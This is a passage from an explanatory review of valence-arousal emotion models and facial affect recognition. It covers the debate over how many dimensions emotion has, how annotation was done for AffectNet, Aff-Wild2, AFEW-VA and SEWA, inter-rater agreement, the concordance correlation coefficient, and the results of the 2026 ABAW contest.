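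| Their reactions to 60 photographs each | 264 | V, steeper on the pleasant side | 18% |
| Their reactions to 16 photographs spread evenly over the valence-arousal plane | 131 | Slightly rising line | 9% |
| Their reactions to nine modern paintings | 167 | V, steeper on the pleasant side | 3% |
| Daily life in Europe, about 59 reports each | 80 | V, with nearly equal arms | 1% |
| Daily life in the United States, about 201 reports each | 349 | V, steeper on the pleasant side | 1% |

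Seven of the eight sets showed a V-shaped relation between valence and arousal. In the first, *b*₁ was 0.79 and *b*₃ was −0.27, on scales from −4 to +4. Photographs 3 points on the unpleasant side of neutral were therefore about 2.4 points more arousing than neutral ones, and those 3 points on the pleasant side were about 1.6 points more arousing.

In most of the sets, however, the V explained very little. Kuppens and colleagues suspected that the well-known collection of photographs behind the first set exaggerates the V, because it may contain few calm but delightful scenes and few exciting but neutral ones. The one set without a V came from 16 photographs chosen to avoid this problem, although reactions to the paintings, also chosen to cover the whole plane, still formed a faint V. There was no consistent support for the upside-down V. Arousal is also not just the strength of a feeling,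 because that would rule out serenity, which is very pleasant and calm, and depression, which is very unpleasant and sluggish. People also differed widely from the average, and some showed no V at all.

The method can hide mixed feelings. In most of the data sets that used separate scales for pleasant and unpleasant feelings, the researchers subtracted one score from the other to get a single valence. A respondent who felt both strongly happy and strongly sad would therefore have counted as neutral. If that person was also highly aroused, the subtraction would have moved a point from an arm of the V to the gap in the middle, making the V look weaker.

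A system that outputs both valence and arousal can use the V to estimate arousal from valence alone. In the first set, the pleasantness of each photograph predicted its arousal with a correlation of about 0.58, the square root of 0.34. A system that had learned nothing about activation could do equally well on similar material by estimating valence and reading arousal off the V. In daily life the same method would give a correlation of about 0.1, and the system would wrongly report high arousal for a blissfully relaxed person. A developer can detect the problem by checking whether the system's arousal estimates are better than the best guess from valence alone. Participants in these eight sets reported their own feelings, so the V in observers' ratings of faces could be stronger or weaker, and developers would have to measure it in their own data.

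### Fear, anger and the dimensions that separate them

Fear and anger lie close together on the circle, but a frightened person is more likely to back away and an angry one to confront someone. In *Emoji as Affective Symbols*, a study in which people rated faces, emoji and emoticons, fearful items averaged 3.65 for valence and 4.19 for arousal, and angry ones 3.27 and 4.72. Happy items averaged 6.94 for valence, more than 3 points higher than either. A system could therefore estimate valence and arousal quite accurately, and its user could still be unable to tell whether a driver was frightened or angry.

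One remedy is to add dimensions. *A Review of Emotion Recognition Using Physiological Signals* describes how the psychologist Albert Mehrabian added dominance, which runs from submissive to dominant and reflects how much control a person has in an emotion. Fear would be low on this axis and anger higher.

Fontaine, Scherer and colleagues (2007), in *The World of Emotions is not Two-Dimensional*, reached a similar conclusion from the meanings of emotion words in three languages. They examined how well 144 features applied to each word. The features covered appraisals of events, bodily changes, expressions, urges to act, subjective experience and attempts to regulate the emotion. They needed four dimensions to represent the similarities and differences between the words: in order of importance, pleasantness, control, arousal and unpredictability.

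In Fontaine and colleagues' results, arousal, one of the circumplex's two dimensions, came third, perhaps partly because of the features chosen. A list that includes appraisals and urges to act can capture differences in control in many ways, whereas the tasks in Russell's 1980 studies (sorting words, rating them, and reporting current feelings) did not ask about appraisals or urges directly. Unpredictability probably emerged as a dimension because of words such as "surprise", which would be rarer in a list of moods. The results also concern the meanings of emotion words. They show that people think of anger and fear as differing in control, but not how much the feelings themselves do.

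### Twenty-seven kinds of feeling, or three

The strongest case against two dimensions is a 2017 study by Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner, which Cowen describes in his doctoral dissertation, *Mapping the passions* (2019). The researchers collected 2,185 varied, emotionally powerful video clips, each 1 to 20 seconds long, and showed samples of them to 853 English-speaking Americans. Some viewers chose every label that applied to a clip from 34 emotion categories, such as awe, amusement and horror. Others rated the clips on 14 nine-point scales, including valence and arousal, and a third group described the clips in their own words.

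Cowen and Keltner used a version of canonical correlation analysis to count the kinds of feeling. They split the judgements of the clips into halves and found 27 combinations of categories that appeared reliably in both. The clips were spread along gradients between categories instead of falling into separate clusters. The 34 categories accounted for most of the information in the 14 scales, but the scales could not account for the categories. Cowen estimates that valence and arousal capture at most 30% of the variance in the emotional experiences that people reliably report.

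In a 2018 comment on the study, Barrett and three colleagues objected that the analysis tested how well the ratings matched categories the researchers had chosen in advance, instead of discovering whether such categories exist. They recommended a conventional factor analysis, which keeps only dimensions that account for more variance than a single item.

In *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion*, Cowen and Keltner (2018) replied that their method discovers dimensions, because no one specifies in advance how many it should find. They added that conventional factor analysis ignores how reliably people use each label, so it could miss a feeling like awe, which viewers report consistently but which does not rise and fall with any other label on the list. The number of dimensions was indeed not set in advance, but the method could not have found more than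 34, or a feeling that had no counterpart among the 34 options.

Some of the gradients may also come from averaging across viewers who felt different emotions, rather than from individual viewers who felt a blend. According to *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, which reuses the data, between 9 and 17 people rated each clip, and the score for a category is the share who chose it. A clip that awes half its viewers and frightens the other half therefore gets the same scores for awe and fear as one that leaves half of them feeling both and the rest neither.

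A later study, *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos and everyday life* (Han and Adolphs, 2024), found three dimensions using about 1,000 of the same clips. More than 1,000 participants rated their feelings on 28 scales, which mixed names of emotions with broader qualities such as valence, safety and fairness. For the clips, valence accounted for 41% of the variance that the scales shared, arousal for 24%, and a third dimension, called generalizability, for 15%. A fourth would have added about two percentage points. Short written stories gave nearly the same three dimensions.

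In reports from everyday life during the COVID-19 pandemic, four dimensions explained only 54% of the shared variance. One of them, on which disgust, fear, surprise and anger scored highly, appeared nowhere else, and Han and Adolphs suggest that it may reflect the stress of that year. Even for the clips, settling on three dimensions took some judgement, because six standard statistical tests gave differing answers of one, four or six.

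Lin, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, explain how the same clips could yield 27 dimensions in one study and 3 in another. Cowen and Keltner asked viewers to choose labels and kept every dimension that viewers used reliably, however little variance it explained. Han and Adolphs asked for ratings on continuous scales and stopped adding dimensions when another would explain little more variance. If people reliably distinguished awe from admiration, but the distinction mattered in only 20 clips out of 2,000, it would count as a dimension under the first rule but be negligible under the second. Lin and colleagues consider both rules defensible. The first measures how finely people can tell feelings apart, and the second measures how many numbers it takes to describe most of what they report.

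The variance that two dimensions explain also depends on which emotions people can choose from. Simhon, Meiran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Valence and Arousal*, showed 110 Israeli students clips meant to evoke disgust, fear, amusement, sexual desire or no emotion. With these five well-separated options, average ratings of valence and arousal predicted 83% of the variance in the labels viewers chose, far above Cowen's 30%.

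Two dimensions were not enough to describe the students' faces. Simhon and colleagues filmed each face with an ordinary camera, a near-infrared camera and a thermal camera, and a machine-learning program predicted from the recordings which of five kinds of clip the student was watching. It was right about 44% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Reported valence and arousal explained only 14% of the variance in the program's output, while the reported labels explained 42%. This suggests that faces carry information about emotions beyond valence and arousal, some of it in blood flow and temperature, which observers cannot see. However, the program was trained to sort recordings into the five kinds, so one would expect its output to follow the labels more closely. The study also left out anger, so it did not test the pair of emotions that the circle handles worst.

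### What the circle was meant to describe

Russell responds to these objections that the circle was not meant to be a complete theory of emotion. By 2003 he was using it to describe only core affect, one part of an emotional episode. When Alice meets the bear, her estimate of what she can do about it belongs to another part, her appraisal of the situation. Fontaine and colleagues' dimension of control describes much the same thing. To that extent the two sides agree about what distinguishes fear from anger, but disagree about whether to treat it as a third dimension or as a separate component. Kuppens and colleagues, including Russell, call valence and arousal fundamental but "not necessarily" the only dimensions of affect.

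This defence is reasonable, and Han and Adolphs' results support the more modest claim, since valence and arousal appeared in stories, videos and daily life. But if the circle leaves out whatever distinguishes fear from anger, the output of a machine that gives only a position on the circle leaves it out too, however accurate the two numbers are. A developer who needs that distinction has to add a dimension such as dominance, predict emotion categories as well, or use information about the situation.

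## How faces are labelled with valence and arousal

Valence-arousal systems learn from ratings made by people who looked at the faces. Most of the faces in the largest collections came from search engines, YouTube and feature films, so nobody asked the people pictured what they were feeling. Annotators mostly either click a point on the valence-arousal plane to rate a still image, or move a joystick to rate a video while it plays.

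### Placing a still image on the plane

The best-known collection of still faces is AffectNet. Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017), in *AffectNet*, describe how they built it by entering 1,250 emotion-related phrases, such as "furious young lady", into three search engines in six languages. They kept more than a million images that contained a face. Twelve annotators at the University of Denver then labelled about 450,000 of them, with only one annotator per image because time and money were short. The annotators first worked through a tutorial and three training sessions, in which they labelled practice images and went over the results with the researchers. The procedure for each image was as follows:

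1. The software displays the image with a box around one face.
2. The annotator picks one of eight categories (neutral, happy, sad, surprise, fear, anger, disgust or contempt), or "none", "uncertain" or "non-face". Images marked "uncertain" or "non-face" get no valence or arousal.
3. The annotator clicks on a point in a circle, with valence running across and arousal running up. The software shows the two values, each between −1 and +1, and does not accept a point outside the circle.
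4. The software checks whether the point lies in a region that the researchers set in advance for the chosen category. If it doesn't, a warning appears. An annotator who is confident can keep the point, and the software marks the image for review.

The region for "happy" covers valence above 0 and arousal from −0.2 to +0.5. Russell's students had put the word "excited" at +0.66 for valence and +0.75 for arousal, so an annotator who labelled an excited face "happy" and clicked there would have got a warning. Annotators could overrule the warnings, but these probably still drew many points into the expected regions. Cardia Neto, Ferrari and Berretti (2026), in *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild*, still found many AffectNet images whose category and position on the plane do not match.

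The tutorial defined valence as "how positive or negative an event is". In Russell's terms, that describes the affective quality of the event, not the state of a person. The annotators saw a face but usually no event, so they presumably judged how the person seemed to feel.

About 354,000 images were labelled with valence and arousal, and nearly two-thirds of them show happy or neutral faces. Only 4% of the images found by searching for fearful faces showed fear, while 29% showed happiness. Mollahosseini and colleagues suspect that people prefer to publish pleasant pictures of themselves.

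The instructions given to annotators can build assumptions into their labels. In *VAD-Net*, Huo and Ge (2025) trained annotators on how the usual emotion categories map onto the dimensions, then had them rate faces on five-point scales from −2 to +2. Their map puts surprise at −1.6 for valence, almost as unpleasant as disgust at −1.8, so an annotator who followed it would rate even a pleasantly surprised face as strongly negative.

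### Tracing a video in real time

A video needs a value for every moment, and clicking through each frame is slow. Kollias and Zafeiriou (2018), in *Aff-Wild2*, describe the quicker method. They collected 260 YouTube videos, using search words such as "reaction", of people opening presents, taking oral exams, riding roller coasters or seeing their newborn baby for the first time. Their four annotators were computer scientists who had worked on face analysis. Each of them did the following:

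1. Read a document of several pages that listed recognisable cues for valence and arousal.
2. Watch the whole video, so as to know which emotions to expect.
3. Trace valence and arousal with a joystick while the video plays, each as a continuous value from −1 to +1.
4. Watch the video again to check the recorded values, and change any that seem wrong.

Annotators usually trace one dimension at a time, since following both at once is hard. *Aff-Wild Database and AffWildNet* (2019), an account of labelling similar videos with the same kind of tool, says the value should describe the present moment, not the whole sequence. It also notes that valence sometimes cannot be read directly from what a person shows. People watching a video, for example, often have no visible expression.

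**Reaction lag.** Annotators always move the joystick after the face has changed. Suppose someone smiles from second 10 to second 12, and two annotators both rate the smile's valence at +0.8, but one reacts after one second and the other after three. The first trace is at +0.8 from second 11 to 13 and the other from second 13 to 15, so their average is +0.4 from second 11 to 15, a value neither annotator intended. The averaged label is neutral for the first second of the smile and stays at +0.4 for three seconds after the smile ends, so a system trained on it would learn that a resting face is mildly pleasant.

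Moving each trace back by a fixed amount would correct the lag in this example, but in practice the lag differs between annotators and even changes within a session (Kossaifi, Walecki and colleagues, 2019, *SEWA DB*). Kollias and Zafeiriou smoothed each trace with a median filter, which replaces each value with the median of a short window around it. This removes jerks of the joystick but doesn't correct the lag.

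Kossaifi and colleagues tried to remove the lag. They recorded 398 people from six cultural backgrounds through their own webcams while they watched adverts and then discussed one by video chat with someone they knew. The researchers selected 538 clips of 10 to 30 seconds from the chats. Five annotators with the same cultural background as the speaker rated each clip with a joystick, which the software read about 66 times a second. The annotators traced each dimension three times, once from the sound, once from the picture and once from both.

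Kossaifi and colleagues merged the five traces with canonical time warping. This method stretches and squeezes the traces in time and combines them so that they correlate as strongly as possible with one another and with measurements of the sound and picture. They used the shared component as the label. Because those measurements helped determine the label, it is biased towards what a computer can measure in the recording. This should make it easier for a system to learn, but also moves the label a little further from what any annotator thought.

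**Rescaling.** The researchers also converted the merged trace to a range from 0 to 1. The usual formula for this is:

new value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

When each recording is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 using its own minimum and maximum, a label of 0.5 can be pleasant in one clip and unpleasant in another. For example, the neutral point becomes 0.25 in a valence trace that runs from −0.2 to +0.6, but 0.75 in one that runs from −0.6 to +0.2. Using one minimum and maximum for the entire collection avoids this problem, although 0.5 still means neutral only if the two extremes are equally far from the neutral point.

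AFEW-VA, a third collection of videos, avoids the lag because its annotators rated the frames one by one. According to iBUG's *AFEW-VA Database for Valence and Arousal Estimation In-The-Wild*, a page by the research group that published it, the 600 clips come from feature films, so the people in them are mostly acting. *Deep Affect Prediction in-the-wild* (2018) reports that the collection has more than 30,000 frames, which two annotators rated in whole numbers from −10 to +10. *AffWild Net and Aff-Wild Database* (2019) explains that the annotators discussed their disagreements until they settled on one value.

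| Data set | Material | Raters | Scale | What becomes the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | About 450,000 images from the web | 12, one per image | −1 to +1, inside a circle | The single rating |
| Aff-Wild2 | 558 YouTube videos of 458 people, 2.8 million frames | Eight for the original 298 videos, four for the 260 added later | −1 to +1 | The average of the smoothed traces (added videos) |
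| AFEW-VA | 600 film clips of 240 people, over 30,000 frames | Two | Whole numbers from −10 to +10 | The value the two raters settled on |
| SEWA | 538 clips from video chats | Five, from the speaker's own culture | 0 to 1, after rescaling | What the aligned traces share |

Researchers who train one system on several of these sets have to put the labels on the same scale, for instance by dividing AFEW-VA's values by 10. This matches the ends of the scales, but a 5 out of 10 for a film actor may still not mean the same as +0.5 for a stranger on YouTube.

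### How far raters agree

To measure agreement, Mollahosseini and colleagues had two annotators rate 36,000 of the AffectNet images independently. Their ratings correlated at .82 for valence and .57 for arousal. The typical difference (root mean square) was 0.34 for valence and 0.36 for arousal, on scales 2 units long. For a third of the images, the annotators disagreed on whether arousal was above or below neutral.

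For the 61% of images where both annotators chose the same emotion category, the correlations rose to .95 and .77. Much of that rise comes from the procedure itself, because the software steers two people who both choose "sad" into the same region of the circle.

For the videos they added to Aff-Wild2, Kollias and Zafeiriou correlated each annotator's traces with those of the other three. The average correlations were .60 for valence and .58 for arousal with the raw traces, and .63 and .60 after smoothing over one second. *Analysing Affective Behavior in the First ABAW 2020 Competition* (2020), which describes a machine-learning contest, gives .63 and .60 for the whole database, although eight annotators had labelled the original videos separately.

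AFEW-VA and SEWA are poorly suited to the same comparison. In AFEW-VA, two people settle on a value by discussion, which leaves no second opinion to compare it with. SEWA's method makes the traces correlate as strongly as it can, so a correlation calculated afterwards would overstate the annotators' agreement.

AffectNet's annotators agreed much more on valence than on arousal. Mollahosseini and colleagues think arousal is more subjective, especially in still images. In Aff-Wild2, agreement on the two differed only slightly, which fits that idea because video shows how quickly and how much a person moves.

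The raw correlations make AffectNet's valence labels look far better than Aff-Wild2's, but they describe pairs of individual raters, and Aff-Wild2's label is an average over four. A standard formula estimates how reliable an average of *k* raters is when pairs of raters correlate at *r*:

reliability = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

With four raters and correlations between raters of .63 for valence and .60 for arousal, the average rating has an estimated reliability of .87 for valence and .86 for arousal. AffectNet has one rater per image, so its reliabilities stay at .82 and .57. The estimates for the average assume that the raters' errors are independent, which is doubtful for four computer scientists who had read the same list of cues. Averaging would not remove an error that all four shared, and measures of agreement would not reveal it.

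The images rated by two people became AffectNet's test set, and Mollahosseini and colleagues picked one of the two ratings at random as the correct answer for each image. Even a system that always predicted the average rating of a large crowd would therefore correlate with the arousal answers at only about .75, the square root of .57.

### Two raters who disagree

Averaging raters' scores works well when they interpret a face the same way and differ only in the exact score. If one gives a smile +0.3 and another gives it +0.5, then +0.4 is a better guess than either. Averaging works badly when raters disagree about what the face expresses.

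Two raters might disagree about a photograph of a woman with raised brows, wide eyes and an open mouth. One thinks she is delighted by a surprise and gives her +0.6 for valence and +0.7 for arousal. The other thinks she is frightened and gives her −0.6 and +0.7. Their average is 0 for valence and +0.7 for arousal, which is closest to the word "tense" on Russell's circle. Neither rater saw her as tense with neutral valence, and she probably did not feel that way.

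Such disagreements are common. When one of AffectNet's annotators chose "fear", the other chose "surprise" 15% of the time. AffectNet's rule of picking one rating at random would label the woman either delighted or frightened, which would at least match one rater's reading. A system trained on many such faces would probably still predict a valence close to 0, because that keeps its average error small. Averaging the two ratings would give her the same label as a face that both raters placed at valence 0 and arousal +0.7. Publishing every rating alongside the average would preserve the difference.

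Another way to deal with ambiguous faces is to leave them out. Huo and Ge used about 18,260 of the 35,887 images in the collection that they relabelled, and excluded those that failed their consistency requirements. The remaining labels are cleaner, but a system that uses them is trained on fewer of the faces that people find hard to read.

### Observers' ratings and the person's own

Agreement among raters is consensus and not accuracy. A few studies have collected both observers' ratings and the person's own for the same recording.

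*The expression and perception of emotions* (Busso and Narayanan, 2008) used recordings of actors improvising scenes in pairs. Six of the actors later watched their own scenes and rated each turn of the dialogue from 1 to 5 for valence, activation (the paper's term for arousal) and dominance. Two untrained listeners rated the same turns. Busso and Narayanan then correlated the ratings of each of the three raters, the actor and the two listeners, with the average of the other two.

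| Ratings by | Valence | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| The actors themselves | .80 | .62 |
| The untrained listeners | .79 | .59 |

The actors' ratings of themselves thus correlated with the other ratings as well as a stranger's did. A correlation does not reflect how much of the scale people use, however, and the actors gave the most extreme valence scores, 1 or 5, to 20% of the turns, against 13% for the listeners. The actors also chose the emotion category "other" and wrote in words such as "irritation" and "shocked" for 10% of turns, against only 1% for the listeners.

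This is about the most favourable case, because actors try to make emotions visible and each rated a feeling they had set out to portray. They may have felt something different while improvising.

In *K-EmoCon, a multimodal sensor dataset for continuous emotion recognition in naturalistic conversations*, Park, Cha and colleagues (2020) filmed 32 students in South Korea as they debated refugee policy in pairs for about ten minutes. Afterwards each student watched the films and rated their own feelings and then their partner's for every five seconds. Five outsiders also rated everyone. All the raters scored valence and arousal from 1 to 5.

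Park and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Because people use scales differently, they first subtracted from each person's ratings the value that person had used most often. In their example, a student rates her cheerfulness as 1 for the first third of the debate and 2 for the rest, while her partner rates it as 3 and then 4. After the subtraction, both sets of ratings become −1 and then 0. Raters who notice the same changes are therefore counted as agreeing, even if they disagree completely about the level.

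Despite this adjustment, agreement was generally low. For arousal, outsiders matched the student's own ratings better than the partner did for 20 of the 32 students, even though the partner had taken part in the debate, and the outsiders' alpha was higher by 0.14 on average. This may be partly because Park and colleagues combined the ratings of five outsiders by majority vote, which smooths out individual quirks, whereas each student had just one partner.

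The low figures should be read with caution, because students in a debate may hold back their expressions and most of the ratings were close to neutral, which leaves few changes to agree about. Agreement could also have looked better than it was, because the students rated their feelings while watching their own faces on screen and so may have judged themselves partly as an outsider would. Park and colleagues told them to report what they had felt and not what their faces showed, but it is hard to know how far anyone can separate the two afterwards.

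*Assessing agreement of observer- and self-annotations in spontaneous multimodal emotion data* (2008) reports a study in which players of a multiplayer video game rated their own arousal and valence, and observers rated a sample of the recordings. Agreement among the observers ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, and agreement between observers and players was somewhat lower.

### What raters take from the scene

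Observers also use cues beyond the face. In *Tracking the affective state of unseen persons*, Chen and Whitney (2019) showed people silent videos with one character's face and body masked. Viewers tracked that character's valence and arousal from the surroundings alone, and their ratings agreed closely with one another. Chen and Whitney concluded that visual context is "not only sufficient but also necessary" for perceiving affect accurately. They judged accuracy by agreement with viewers who saw the whole scene, so the finding concerns perceived affect.

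In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Integration of affective cues in context-rich and dynamic scenes varies across individuals*, Ortega, Murai and Whitney (2025) measured how much each source contributes. They had some people rate a character in the full scene, some with only the background visible, and some with only the character's face and body visible. They then correlated the ratings from each partial view with those from the full scene.

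| Ratings based on | Correlation with full-scene ratings, still frames (593 people) | Correlation with full-scene ratings, videos (227 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The background only | .74 | .84 |
| The face and body only | .79 | .85 |
| The average of those two | .90 | .91 |

Ratings of the background predicted the full-scene ratings almost as well as ratings of the character did, and the average of the two came closer than either. The character ratings also reflected posture and gesture, so the face alone might have done worse. These are group averages, which hide differences between viewers. When 124 people each rated all three versions, a viewer's ratings of the full scene correlated at only .48 with their own ratings of the background and .55 with their own ratings of the character.

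The clips were rich in context, and the background would matter less in a portrait against a plain wall. But many of the faces in the training data appear in scenes. AffectNet's annotators saw the image around the boxed face, and Aff-Wild2's annotators watched the whole video before rating it with a joystick. Ortega and colleagues give the example of a neutral face at a funeral, which observers tend to read as sad, so a valence rating of −0.5 for that face would mostly reflect the funeral.

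The systems, however, often receive only the face. Kollias and Zafeiriou cut the faces out of the frames and shrank them to 96 by 96 pixels before training. Their system therefore has to predict ratings that were based partly on things outside the cropped image. It can do so only by learning which faces tend to appear in which scenes, and the resulting guess may be wrong at a funeral or in a driver's cab.

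### What a label can stand for

A valence or arousal label records the impression that a face and its surroundings made on one or more raters, who were given particular instructions and a particular scale. These labels are suitable for some purposes, such as helping a film studio predict how viewers will read an actor's expression. The average of several raters' labels is a good measure of this perceived affect, provided that the raters resemble the intended audience.

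Researchers describe valence and arousal labels in different ways. Georgiou and colleagues treat AffectNet's and Aff-Wild2's labels as judgements of displayed behaviour. In *OpenAHBU*, a free toolkit for analysing faces, Wu, Huo and colleagues (2026) list valence and arousal under "human psychological states" and put facial expressions in a separate group of observable attributes. They train on AffectNet, Aff-Wild2, AFEW-VA and SEWA, where onlookers provided the valence and arousal labels. Describing these labels as psychological states therefore assumes that onlookers read feelings accurately, and the evidence for that is mixed.

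Training a system on felt affect requires people's own reports of their feelings. SEWA's participants filled in a questionnaire about their emotional state after every advert and again after the video chat. The questionnaire gave one answer for a chat of about three minutes, while the joystick gave about 66 readings a second. This may be one reason why developers train on onlookers' ratings.

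## How machine-learning systems estimate valence and arousal from a face

Research groups compare their valence-arousal systems in a recurring contest called Affective Behavior Analysis in-the-Wild (ABAW), which uses the Aff-Wild2 videos and their joystick labels. *From Affect to Complex Behavior* (Kollias, Tzirakis and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the tenth contest. *Team RAS in 10th ABAW Competition* (Ryumina, Axyonov and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which combines most of the techniques that rival teams use.

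### From a video to two numbers

The system first has to find the face in each frame and crop it. Kollias and colleagues supplied every team with crops, including a set aligned using the positions of the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth. Alignment puts these points in roughly the same place in every image, so the later steps do not have to learn that a tilted face can have the same expression as an upright one. Ryumina and colleagues ran their own detector instead. Some clips contain several faces, and the detector's output sometimes switched from one person to another, so the researchers checked the results by hand and removed faces that might belong to the wrong person. A live product in a car or a shop would have to do this automatically.

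A crop of 240 by 240 pixels in three colours contains 172,800 numbers, most of which depend more on skin, light and hair than on expression. An encoder, a neural network that summarises an image, reduces them to 256 numbers. The 356 training videos in Aff-Wild2 show too few people to train a good encoder from scratch. The winning team therefore started with a network trained to recognise objects in ordinary photographs, then trained it on ten collections of labelled faces to predict emotion categories, valence and arousal.

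A single frame can be misleading, for instance if it shows a mouth halfway through a word, so the next network, a Transformer, compares each frame with those around it. It processes windows of 400 frames, about 13 seconds of video at 30 frames a second, and each window starts 150 frames after the last. Where the detector found no face, the system uses the features of the nearest frame that has one. Other teams use different networks for this step. *Mamba-VA* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first applies a temporal convolutional network, which combines neighbouring frames, and then Mamba, a type of network that processes long sequences with less computation than a Transformer.

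The last step is regression, which turns the features into the two outputs. In its simplest form, each output is a weighted sum:

valence = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *b*

The *f*s are the features, and training sets the weights and the constant *b*. Arousal has its own weights and constant.

Ryumina and colleagues built a second branch for the voice, which can help when a face is turned away or hardly moves. It passes four-second audio clips through WavLM, a speech network that other researchers had adapted to recognize emotion in podcasts. The sound in Aff-Wild2 is often noisy, so the team trained this branch only on clips in which the person's mouth was open long enough to suggest speech.

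A third branch uses Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. For each segment of video, the model receives 16 frames and a written request to describe the person's valence and arousal and the visible evidence for them in the face, posture, gestures and scene. The system uses the list of numbers produced by the model's last layer rather than a written answer. Another network then tracks how these numbers change from segment to segment.

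Finally, the system combines the three branches. For each frame, it calculates how much weight to give the face and the vision-language features, so that a blurred or hidden face can count for less. It then adds information from a short summary of the sound.

Many systems also smooth their output. Savchenko and Tsypliakova (2026), in *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition*, describe a lightweight system that replaces each prediction with the average of the predictions in a window of frames centred on it. This reduces flicker, but the average includes later frames, so a live system would have to delay its output or average only over past frames.

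### The concordance correlation coefficient

The contest scores each system by comparing its predictions with the raters' labels. An ordinary correlation would ignore two kinds of error, because it stays the same if every prediction is too high by the same amount or if the predictions cover only part of the range. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) counts both. For labels *x* and predictions *y*:

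CCC = 2·cov(*x*, *y*) / (var(*x*) + var(*y*) + (mean(*x*) − mean(*y*))²)

It runs from −1 to 1, and a system that gives every frame the same value scores 0.

Suppose the valence labels of four frames are −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and a system predicts 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Each prediction is half the label plus 0.2, so the correlation is a perfect 1. The labels have a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.20, the predictions have a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.05, and the covariance is 0.10:

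CCC = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.01) = 0.77

The narrow range of the predictions accounts for most of the loss in the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). If the predictions had covered the full range but all been 0.1 too high, the CCC would have been 0.98.

Developers often train systems on this score directly, using 1 − CCC as the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Kim and Riggan (2026), in *Quality-Aware Multimodal Fusion Reveals Implicit Identity in Valence-Arousal Features*, add the loss for valence to the loss for arousal. Average squared error is an older choice of loss, and it favours different behaviour from 1 − CCC when a face is hard to read.

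Suppose a system's predictions can correlate with the labels at no more than 0.6. It minimises squared error by keeping its predictions close to the average, with 0.6 times the spread of the labels, which gives a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 0.53. Stretching the same predictions to the full spread of the labels raises the CCC to 0.60, but it also raises the average squared error from 0.64 to 0.80 of the labels' variance. Training on CCC alone therefore encourages a system to output more extreme values than its information justifies. Savchenko and Tsypliakova use a loss that combines squared error with CCC.

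### What each step and each input adds

Savchenko and Tsypliakova report the CCC of their system at three stages of its construction, measured on the contest's 76 validation videos:

| System | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| The organisers' baseline | .24 | .20 |
| Face network trained only on other data | .413 | .229 |
| The same, with one layer trained on Aff-Wild2 | .469 | .538 |
| The same, with smoothing | .510 | .615 |

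The face network learned to estimate valence and arousal from AffectNet's still photographs. Its valence estimates transferred to video fairly well, but its arousal estimates were hardly better than the baseline's. The arousal score more than doubled when a single layer was added. Some of that gain may come from rescaling, because one layer can stretch and shift the outputs to match how Aff-Wild2's raters used the scale, which raises CCC.

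Smoothing added .041 for valence and .077 for arousal without using any new information about the face. Smoothing suits the labels as well as the faces, because the raters used a joystick, which cannot follow every twitch, and the researchers who prepared the added videos also smoothed the raters' traces.

Ryumina and colleagues tested their branches separately and together on the same 76 videos, and submitted some of the combinations to the contest's hidden test:

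| Input | Valence | Arousal | Mean | Mean on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | .587 | .651 | .619 | .54 |
| Voice | .342 | .464 | .403 | – |
| Vision-language model, frames only | .250 | .552 | .401 | – |
| Vision-language model, frames and written request | .429 | .648 | .539 | – |
| Face and voice | .625 | .667 | .646 | .58 |
| Face, voice and vision-language model (frames and request) | .610 | .688 | .649 | .61 |
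| The same three inputs, weighted by reliability | .608 | .707 | .658 | .62 |

The face was the best single source for both valence and arousal. Adding the voice raised the valence score (+.038) more than the arousal score (+.016). Adding the vision-language model then raised arousal but lowered valence by .015, so the system without it had the highest valence score in the table. This is a little surprising, because the model received the scene and the person's posture, which the raters had also seen and which strongly influence how observers judge feelings. But the loss is small and was measured on 76 videos, and the system with the vision-language model did better on the test videos, for which Ryumina and colleagues give only the mean of the two dimensions.

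The vision-language model's features scored .429 for valence when the model received a written request with the frames, and .250 when it received the frames alone. In such a model, the features are internal numbers that depend on what a user asks, and a question about feelings seems to bring out more of the relevant information.

The voice's contribution depends on how a system processes it. Savchenko and Tsypliakova used a general speech network, wav2vec 2.0, alone and scored −.011 for valence, no better than a constant guess, and .244 for arousal. Ryumina and colleagues' voice branch scored much higher, at .342 and .464, probably because its network had already been trained on emotional speech and because they had removed stretches where the mouth was closed.

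Arousal scored higher than valence in all these results except the baseline and the untrained face network. This pattern is common on Aff-Wild2 but not universal. Liang and colleagues' system, which uses only the picture, reached .545 for valence and .385 for arousal on the same validation videos.

A system that uses both face and voice can fail when one is missing. Kim and Riggan's network multiplies the features from each input by a weight between 0 and 1, according to how useful that input seems in the clip. During training, it also drops the less reliable input more often, so that it learns to work with only one. Removing the face or the voice entirely lowered the CCC by 7.5% to 34.4%, depending on the set-up.

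### The 2026 results

The tenth contest used 594 videos of 584 people, with labels for almost three million frames. Teams received 356 videos for training and 76 for validation (also called the development set), both with labels. The organisers kept the labels of the other 162 for the test and allowed each team up to five attempts. Teams could start from networks trained on other data, but could use only valence and arousal labels to develop their systems further. The score is the mean of the two CCCs:

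| Place | Team | Inputs | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RAS | Face, voice, vision-language model | .62 |
| 2 | EmoDX | Face and voice, with weights that shift according to reliability | .58 |
| 3 | IMLAB | Face and voice, guided by text | .53 |
| 4 | HSEmotion (Savchenko and Tsypliakova) | Light face network, smoothing | .52 |
| – | Organisers' baseline | Face | .20 |

The third-placed team used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. According to *Distance-aware Soft Prompt Guidance for Multimodal Valence-Arousal Estimation* (2026), most systems treat the task purely as fitting numbers and ignore what different regions of the valence-arousal plane mean. The team therefore attached text descriptions to regions of the plane and used them to guide the face features.

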